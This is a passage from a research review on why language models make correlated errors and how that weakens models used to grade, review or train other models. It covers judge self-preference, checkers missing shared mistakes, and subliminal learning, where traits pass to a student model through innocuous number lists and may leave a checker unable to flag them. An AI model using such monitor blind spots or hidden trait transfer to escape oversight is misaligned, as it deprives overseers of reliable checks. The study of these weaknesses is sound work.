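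2. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. Two unrelated models with these averages, which spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, would agree with probability E = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1), where k is the number of options.
3. CAPA is (O − E) / (1 − E), the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be.

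A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models of their accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose that two models answer two questions with options A, B and C, and that A is right both times:

| Question | Model 1's probabilities for A, B, C | Model 2's probabilities for A, B, C | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.63 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.64 |
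| 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.03 + 0.63 + 0 = 0.66 |

The observed agreement is 0.65. Each model gives the right option a probability of 0.5 on average, so E is 0.25 + 0.25 / 2 = 0.375, and CAPA is 0.275 / 0.625 = 0.44. If model 2 had put its 0.7 on C in the second question, the models' most probable answers would have been different wrong options. The second sum would then fall to 0.03, and CAPA to −0.06. Error consistency would be 1 in both cases, because each model's most probable answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second.

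Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held for two benchmarks, and for each of the 14 subjects in the larger one. One alternative measure, the average distance between two models' probabilities, showed no trend, but it doesn't adjust for accuracy. CAPA also predicts how generously one model grades another and how much a model gains from training on another's answers.

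CAPA and the 60% figure both assume that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. This is a weakness because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so the same option would sometimes mislead even unrelated models.

### Three forecasters and fifteen lawyers

Language models also make similar errors in forecasting, where they have no tempting wrong options to choose from. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent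 forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). The result was much the same when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

These correlations exaggerate how far the models share faulty judgment, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing each toss a coin to choose between 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors correlate at 0.86, since both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The effective number still correctly measures how little averaging helps, because an average of ignorant forecasts is nearly as wrong as a single one, but it can't show that the models share a bias.

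All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. More accurate forecasts were possible, since the human forecasters on Metaculus had about half the models' average squared error. The models were from the GPT-4o generation and are now well out of date.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. On 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that figure is the rate at which pairs of models agreed, choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%.

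A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, and three other models also beat the vote. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. The average model was right on about 75% of questions. If 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions, but the actual vote improved on the average model by only about 10 points.

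At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This share, called the oracle accuracy, is the highest accuracy possible for any method that chooses among the models' answers. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised way of combining the votes recovers it. The figure probably does not show that much knowledge, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

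Chen measured the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Neither voting nor picking one model's answer can get those questions right. Chen found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) that none of 67 models from 21 providers answered correctly. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The answers were open-ended, so lucky guesses were rare. When Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%.

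Pairwise correlations don't determine this joint failure rate. Take three models and four questions. Suppose all three models miss the first question, and each model also misses a different one of the other three. Every model then misses two questions, and every pair misses one in common, as expected by chance. Now suppose instead that no model misses the first question, and a different pair misses each of the other three. The failure rates and pairwise correlations are the same, but the three models never all miss the same question. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate.

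### Perhaps the questions are just hard

Models could fail together without sharing a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and any model has a 5% chance of getting an easy one wrong and a 45% chance of getting a hard one wrong. Within each half, the models err independently. Each model is wrong 25% of the time, so if errors were independent across the whole test, two models would both be wrong on 6.25% of questions. They are both wrong on (0.05² + 0.45²) / 2 = 10.25%, which is a correlation of 0.21 between their errors. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about separately written programs.

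*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published study, estimated how much of the overlap question difficulty accounts for. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018. The two numbers come from different measures, so the adjustment may not explain the whole drop, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be included. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small correlation of 0.068 between model families remained after the adjustment.

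Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined the objection more rigorously in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with whom they share an author. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts from these how likely the model is to be right. They treated every answer option as a separate item so that the method could also account for tempting wrong options. They then subtracted the predictions from the models' actual results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated. The correlations were at least as strong as in the earlier studies when the predictions left out question difficulty, but shrank substantially when they included it, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

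But researchers infer a question's difficulty from how many models fail it, and this can hide flaws the models share. If a study includes only two copies of one system, both will fail the same questions. Researchers using this method will conclude that those questions are very hard and the rest very easy, and will find no shared flaw.

Jo and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations became indistinguishable from noise, and they reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

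Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on HELM share flaws or simply find the same questions hard. In the Hugging Face data, however, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than accuracy or subject, so Jo and colleagues concluded that question difficulty did not explain all of the similarity. In a simpler check, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average CAPA was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, and slightly higher for the hardest questions. They took this to mean that difficulty does not drive the trend with capability, but their measure of difficulty also came from the models under study.

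Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for tempting wrong options differently in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than estimated, although the method did not adjust for some questions being harder than others.

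Pairs of models that write more alike also had a larger excess of shared wrong answers. Tieman and Markou measured similarity using the models' answers to a separate set of open-ended prompts. They compared how well two models' texts compressed together and apart, since shared patterns make a combined file smaller, and corrected for the mix of characters in each text. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible excess, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the most different pairs 0.09. We would not expect this difference if shared errors came only from questions that are hard for all models or wrong answers that all models tend to choose.

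Multiple-choice tests can also make models agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. Most of the pattern came from one very small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement among strong models.

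### A shared failure with no shared flaw

A joint failure does the same damage to someone relying on a check, whatever its cause. In the example with easy and hard questions, the models share no flaw, but the second model is wrong on 41% of the questions the first gets wrong (10.25 / 25), compared with 25% of all questions. Adjusting for difficulty would bring the correlation to zero, but it would not help the second model catch any more errors.

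The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. If two models fail together because they come from the same family, replacing one with a model from another family should help. If the question is hard for every available model, the replacement will fail too, and the team needs a check other than another model's opinion.

All 15 models failed on five of the Colombian law questions. Manrique and colleagues judged that one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to prefer a concrete option. Another question, which only one model got right, concerned a court ruling from after the models' training. The ambiguous question is a flaw in the test. Giving the models the missing document or the ruling might solve those two cases,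 but adding a sixteenth model probably would not.

### Why better models might err alike

Flawed questions may partly explain why accurate models make similar mistakes. Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. Models that know the material will all give the same correct answer to those questions and be marked wrong. These questions could make up 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but 20% of the errors of a model that scores 90%. Kim and colleagues raise a related possibility, that some wrong options are closer to the truth, so more accurate models tend to choose them.

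Common training data is the most obvious explanation for errors shared by different companies' models, since the major developers all train on large parts of the public internet. Spiro offers some indirect evidence for this. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated and underestimated events in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models could have absorbed these tendencies from human writing. However, the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in questions settled after the launch.

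Developers also train models on text that other models have written, which could copy errors directly from one company's model to another's. This could produce a pair like text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, but so could an undisclosed common base model. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on examples of requests and good responses. They suggest that developers may use similar examples for this training. Those examples could have come from other models or from a common human source, and the study's data can't be used to tell which.

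The evidence on architecture is thin because it comes from only a handful of models. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon models from the same developer. One is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other uses a design called Mamba. Before instruction tuning, the two were more alike than either was to models from other developers, which suggests that training matters more than design. But after instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with a Llama transformer, compared with 0.07 for the Mamba model, so design may matter as well.

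Another hypothesis is that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. Goel and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that the internal representations of image and language models become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can translate one model's numerical representation of a text into another's. If separately trained models arrive at similar representations, their errors could converge even without a common developer or design.

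Convergence would explain shared right answers more easily than shared wrong ones. Models that all get closer to the truth should agree more, but they need not make the same mistakes where they still fall short. For their mistakes to match, their representations would need to have the same gaps or distortions, which common training data could cause. Convergence may therefore be how common data leads to common errors, rather than a competing explanation.

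Models also resemble each other where there are no right answers. The Hechinger Report describes a study called "Artificial Hivemind", in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Asked for a metaphor for time, the models overwhelmingly chose a river. Raising the randomness of their output did not help. Jiang blames alignment training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, because it rewards safe, conventional responses. But Tieman and Markou found that similarity of meaning between two models' open-ended answers did not by itself predict how often they would fail together.

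All of this evidence comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Goel and colleagues note that to show similarity itself causes the trouble, researchers would need a way to make a model less like the others without making it less capable, which remains an open problem.

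## Models that grade and train other models

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, review their code and label their training examples. In each of these jobs one model oversees another, and an error that both make can remain in the result uncorrected.

### How a grader rewards its own mistakes

A grader without an answer key has to rely on what it knows. In the simplest case, it solves each question itself and marks an answer right if the two match. Kim and colleagues simulated this on their two leaderboards, with the most accurate model from each developer or architecture as the grader. A model's grade is then the share of questions on which it agrees with the grader. The grade exceeds the model's true accuracy by

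(share where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the grader is wrong)

Suppose a grader is right on 80 of 100 questions and grades three models:

| Graded model | Both right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | True score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, other developer | 55 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 60 | 64 |
| Weaker, same developer | 55 | 5 | 15 | 14 | 60 | 69 |
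| Stronger, other developer | 75 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 90 | 78 |

The stronger model's true lead over the weaker model related to the grader is 30 points, but the grader's scores show a lead of only 9. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those with the same developer or architecture, and underrated more accurate ones.

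A grader usually reads an answer and judges it, so it may notice an error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested whether a grader's similarity to the model it grades still matters in this setting. From a hard multiple-choice benchmark, they took 8,707 questions that also make sense without the options, and gave each to 39 models, once with the options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader (CAPA). Nine graders then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the official answers.

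One grader, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

The grades a model gave correlated with its similarity to the models it graded, at 0.84 on average. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, since weak models are less similar to capable graders. With the graded model's accuracy held fixed, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for all nine graders. Graders also gave higher grades to similar models outside their own family, so barring a grader from grading models from its own family would not remove the bias.

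### Preference where no answer is right

Graders also compare answers to open-ended requests, where it is unclear what counts as right. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families chose the better of two answers to each of 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pairing of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments across all judges, and no judge saw its own answers.

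Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is a misleading way to measure bias, because some families' answers are better. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and other families' answers 46% on average, a gap of 16 points. But Qwen's answers were good, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's bias was 7.6 points. The Yi judge had almost no bias by the first method, but compared with the other judges it also had a bias of 7.6 points. By this second method, all four families showed a positive bias, from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

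The family effect did not shrink after adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Familiarity may explain much of it. Tokens (words or pieces of words) were about twice as predictable to the judges in their own family's text as in other families' text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the answers still affected the judges' choices far more than their origin did. When the two answers swapped places, judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases.

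*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to answers from their own model families, but Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores.

### Panels of judges

A panel drawn from several model families might cancel out these biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual sole judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also cost seven to eight times as much.

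Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its agreement on the first dataset rose from 0.63 to 0.73, still slightly below the panel's.

Later tests were less encouraging. On Kohli's main dataset, nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same error rates at each level of difficulty but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by more elaborate methods, narrowed such gaps by at most 11%.

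Kohli suggests that the two studies differ because the earlier one compared its panel with an average judge. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the earlier panel beat every one of its members on two of the three datasets. The difference in tasks may matter more. The 2024 judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, so many of their errors were probably slips. Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they shared a tendency to choose "contradiction". Wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine got wrong, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions.

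A panel of models can be useful even when its members make many of the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every combination alone. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

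Choosing the strongest judges from different companies may do very little to make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models on 400 pairs of responses. Errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between these frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five open judges to the six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.5 percentage points, and by 4 points on a safety dataset where the frontier models had a smaller advantage.

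### Reviewers from the same family or another

A grader gives a verdict, while a reviewer has to find the error. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 documents, programs and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Each contained five planted errors. A new session of the same Claude model and three models from other developers reviewed them, all with the same instructions and without the conversation that had produced the work:

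| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

By this count, about 70% of the findings were false alarms, though some may have been real defects that nobody planted. On a score that combines both columns, Song found no significant difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude. The small Gemini Flash model found fewer errors than Claude found in its own work.

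One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But on the 145 errors that Song could use to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. Two Claude reviews both found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, so changing the developer made only a modest difference to which errors the reviewers found.

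The results also varied by type of work. Claude had the best combined score on programs, but every reviewer from another developer beat it on documents. These comparisons are rough because the scoring program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English. According to the run logs, Claude had also planted the errors. Because these errors were deliberate, the experiment probably leaves out mistakes that the writer believes are correct, which are the ones an outside reviewer should help most to catch.

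Lu and colleagues studied errors that models made while trying to solve problems. Among twelve models, a checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution when its own solutions were closer in meaning to those of the model that wrote it. This held between model families as well as within them, so coming from a different developer is only a rough sign that a checker will be useful. Training in step-by-step reasoning made two generations of Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking other families' answers.

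Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but confirming an obscure fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

### When the outside reviewer is weaker

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against always choosing an outside reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems and reviewed both their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a new version.

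| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's drafts than Claude did, and broke four times as many. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Ten wrong drafts are too few to say which model is better at finding Claude's mistakes, but the damage to correct drafts is clear. A prompt that let the reviewer leave a draft unchanged when it found no definite error might have prevented some of this damage. One of the fixes involved no reasoning and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the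 test program from reading the answer.

Claude was the stronger programmer here, so the results could be explained by a strong reviewer helping a weak writer. They don't show that using models from different families helped.

A checker's accuracy can matter more than its family. The earlier formula for the chance of missing an error, p + r(1 − p), gave author and checker the same error rate p and a correlation r between their errors. If the checker's error rate is q instead, the chance on yes-or-no questions is

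q + r × √(q(1 − q)(1 − p) / p)

The table below assumes an author who is wrong 10% of the time. The first three rows use the correlations from *SynthAVE*. The last row uses the correlation between frontier and open judges from Hossain and colleagues, along with the open judges' error rate.

| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation | Author's errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
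| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.53 | 58% | 5% |
| Other family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.34 | 41% | 7% |
| Other family, less accurate | 20% | 0.34 | 61% | 15% |
| Other family, much less accurate | 34% | 0.07 | 44% | 33% |

A checker from another model family is clearly better at catching errors than an equally accurate one from the author's own family. If it errs twice as often, it misses slightly more than the same-family checker. A much weaker checker can still catch many errors if its own errors rarely overlap with the author's, but it rejects a third of the good work. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. A person who rechecks the rejected work loses some time, while a reviewer that rewrites it may destroy a correct answer.

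### Learning from a weaker teacher

Models also oversee other models by labelling their training examples. In 2024, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, even though those labels include mistakes. They called this weak-to-strong generalization.

Goel and colleagues tested whether a student model gains more when it differs from its teacher. They paired four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. Each teacher was trained on the task before the student learned from its labels. The training method gave some weight to the student's own confident answers, so the student did not have to copy every label.

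Students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% after, while their teachers averaged 79.2%. Students gained less from teachers whose answers were more similar to their own before training, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, but remained statistically significant.

Goel and colleagues explain this by complementary knowledge, meaning what one model knows and the other does not. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and a student on 60. Training gives the student two-thirds of what only the teacher knew, and costs it a quarter of what only the student knew:

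| Pair | Both right | Only teacher right | Only student right | Both wrong | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 18 | 8 | 22 | 60 + 12 − 2 = 70 |
| Different | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 + 20 − 5 = 75 |

The models in both pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair's student becomes more accurate than its teacher. When a teacher and student make the same mistake, the teacher's label confirms it.

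Burns and colleagues instead proposed that the labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has. To separate the two explanations, Goel and colleagues also trained each student on the true answers, to estimate everything that could be drawn out of it. On questions that this version got right and the teacher got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, which the teacher's knowledge can't explain. The student trained on the teacher's labels was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the version trained on true answers got wrong.

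Both explanations therefore seem partly correct. Some of the 42.2% may be luck, since two training runs of the same model will differ on some questions anyway. Students trained on the true answers reached 86.3%. Counting every question that either these students or the teacher got right would give 89.2%, so weak-to-strong training leaves a good deal of the available knowledge unused.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

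A student can also pick up traits that its training data never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers throw out any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
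3. A student that has never seen the prompt about cats trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it may now answer "cat" far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer largely required teacher and student to have the same base model. Later work suggests the condition is less strict, though sharing a base model still makes a large difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer even between small models with different starting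 weights, training text and architectures.

One explanation is that the cat prompt shifts the teacher's internal state in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Learning to predict those numbers shifts the student's internal state in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that such directions help predict the same model's output much more reliably than another model's, which would explain why the trait passes more easily between closely related models.

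The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common method called LoRA, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At the best setting, a Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

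A checker that only reads another model's output is not trained on it, so these experiments don't show that it would acquire the other model's traits. But if a developer trains the checker on output from the model it will later check, the checker is more likely to pick up that model's quirks when the two share a base model, and it may then fail to flag them. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the problem, because the number lists look harmless. The developer would have to test the checker's behaviour after training.

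Choosing a checker from another model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which hidden influence crossed model families through natural language, which is mostly what agents exchange.

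## Groups of agents that must pool what they know

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the full question, and the danger was that they would all make the same mistake. In many real tasks, each agent has only part of the evidence. One might read a system's network logs while another reads its hardware sensors, and neither can find the fault alone. These agents have to talk, which also exposes them to each other's mistakes. Psychologists studied this trade-off in human groups for decades before anyone built teams of language models.

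### Groupthink

The best-known account of how discussion goes wrong is the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of "groupthink". In a 1972 book of case studies, he blamed it for several disastrous decisions, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group want to stay united, so they drift towards one view and hold back information that might contradict it.

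The account is plausible, but case studies are weak evidence for it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) calls them anecdotal and argues that they can't establish a general rule that groups judge well only when their members are independent. Hindsight can also bias case studies, because someone who knows that a decision failed will look for signs of conformity and may overlook the same signs in a group that succeeded.

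Laboratory experiments tested part of the account more directly. Solomon Asch found in 1951 that people would give an obviously false answer to a factual question after learning that everyone else disagreed with them. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard compared participants who could see each other with participants who exchanged answers anonymously. The anonymous participants conformed less, but still conformed. Becker takes this as evidence that people follow a group both to avoid its disapproval and because other people's answers are evidence about the truth. Anonymity weakens the first influence, but the second remains as long as members can see each other's answers.

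### A panel that hires the wrong person

In 1985, Stasser and Titus studied another way discussion can fail, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows the facts that favour a bad option, but the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members, so nobody can see that it is the best until the group puts those facts together.

Suppose three interviewers must choose between two candidates, Ash and Birch, and every strength counts equally:

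| Candidate | Strengths known to all three | Strengths known to only one | Strengths each interviewer sees | Total strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | 6 (two per interviewer) | 2 | 6 |
| Birch | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each interviewer sees three strengths for Birch and two for Ash. Without discussion, they would all choose Birch, though Ash has twice as many strengths overall.

Discussion may not correct their mistake, because all three interviewers can bring up each fact about Birch but only one can bring up each fact about Ash. If each interviewer mentions any given fact they know with a probability of 20%, a fact about Birch comes up 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) and a fact about Ash 20% of the time. On average, an interviewer then learns 0.8 of the four strengths of Ash's that they didn't know about. Added to the two they already knew, that makes 2.8 for Ash against 3 for Birch, so Birch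 still leads. If they each mentioned half of what they knew, Ash would lead by an average of 4 to 3.

The interviewers each reasoned correctly from incomplete evidence and made the same error. They did not share a flaw, as the fraud detectors did in Reid and colleagues' example, or follow one another, as in the product launch example. They need to exchange more facts. Replacing an interviewer with someone of a different background or using secret ballots would not prevent the error.

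*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) cites decades of research finding that human groups reliably fail at tasks that require them to pool what each member knows.

### Estimates that converge without improving

Hidden profiles concern facts that people fail to share. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied people who shared only their conclusions. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Depending on the question, they saw nothing between rounds, the average of the group's last answers, or all the group's answers so far. They earned money only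 for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to agree.

Some guesses were so large that they made the ordinary average misleading. On the murder question, the average first guess was 838, but the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives very large numbers less weight. The geometric mean for the murder question was 174.

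When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the estimates on each side of the true value and taking the smaller count, so a group of twelve scores 6 when the estimates are evenly split and 0 when the true value lies outside their range. Seeing other answers lowered the score by about one, and the students became more confident.

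The ambiguity decomposition implies that if disagreement falls and the group's error stays the same, the students' average error must have fallen too. Becker reports that Farrell's later analysis of the same data confirmed this. So the students learned something from each other, and the group's estimate was no worse than before. But the group lost a warning sign, because someone who asked it for advice would have found a narrow range of confident answers, even though it was about as wrong as when its answers were widely scattered.

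### Why influence sometimes helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a similar experiment with larger groups and got a better result. Groups of 40 people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their answers twice. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four neighbours. In others, one central person was connected to everyone else, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

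The table gives errors in standard deviations of people's first answers, before and after the two revisions:

| Group | Error of the group's average, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has four neighbours | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose first answer pulls the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose first answer pulls the group away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
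| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

With equal connections, the average improved in 12 of 13 trials. People moving towards each other does not by itself improve the average. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 90, 100, 110 and 180, for an average of 120. If all four move halfway to the average, their guesses become 105, 110, 115 and 150, and the average is still 120. The average improves to 112.5 if only the person who guessed 180 moves, and worsens to 127.5 if only the other three move.

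Influence therefore helps when the people who are most wrong also move the most. Becker and colleagues found that, among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.25). This tendency improved the group's average when everyone was equally connected, but with one person at the centre, the result depended mostly on that person's answer. Putting the most accurate person at the centre would not have solved this, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another.

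The students in Lorenz and colleagues' study all saw the same information about each other, so equal influence doesn't explain why the study found no clear improvement. Becker argues that the study was too small to detect one. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on both the structure of the network and how the first estimates are distributed.

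Even in the successful groups, agreement grew much more than accuracy. The spread of estimates shrank by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55, while the error of the average estimate shrank by 11%. Anyone who judged reliability by the narrower spread would have been overconfident in these groups too.

### Language models with scattered facts

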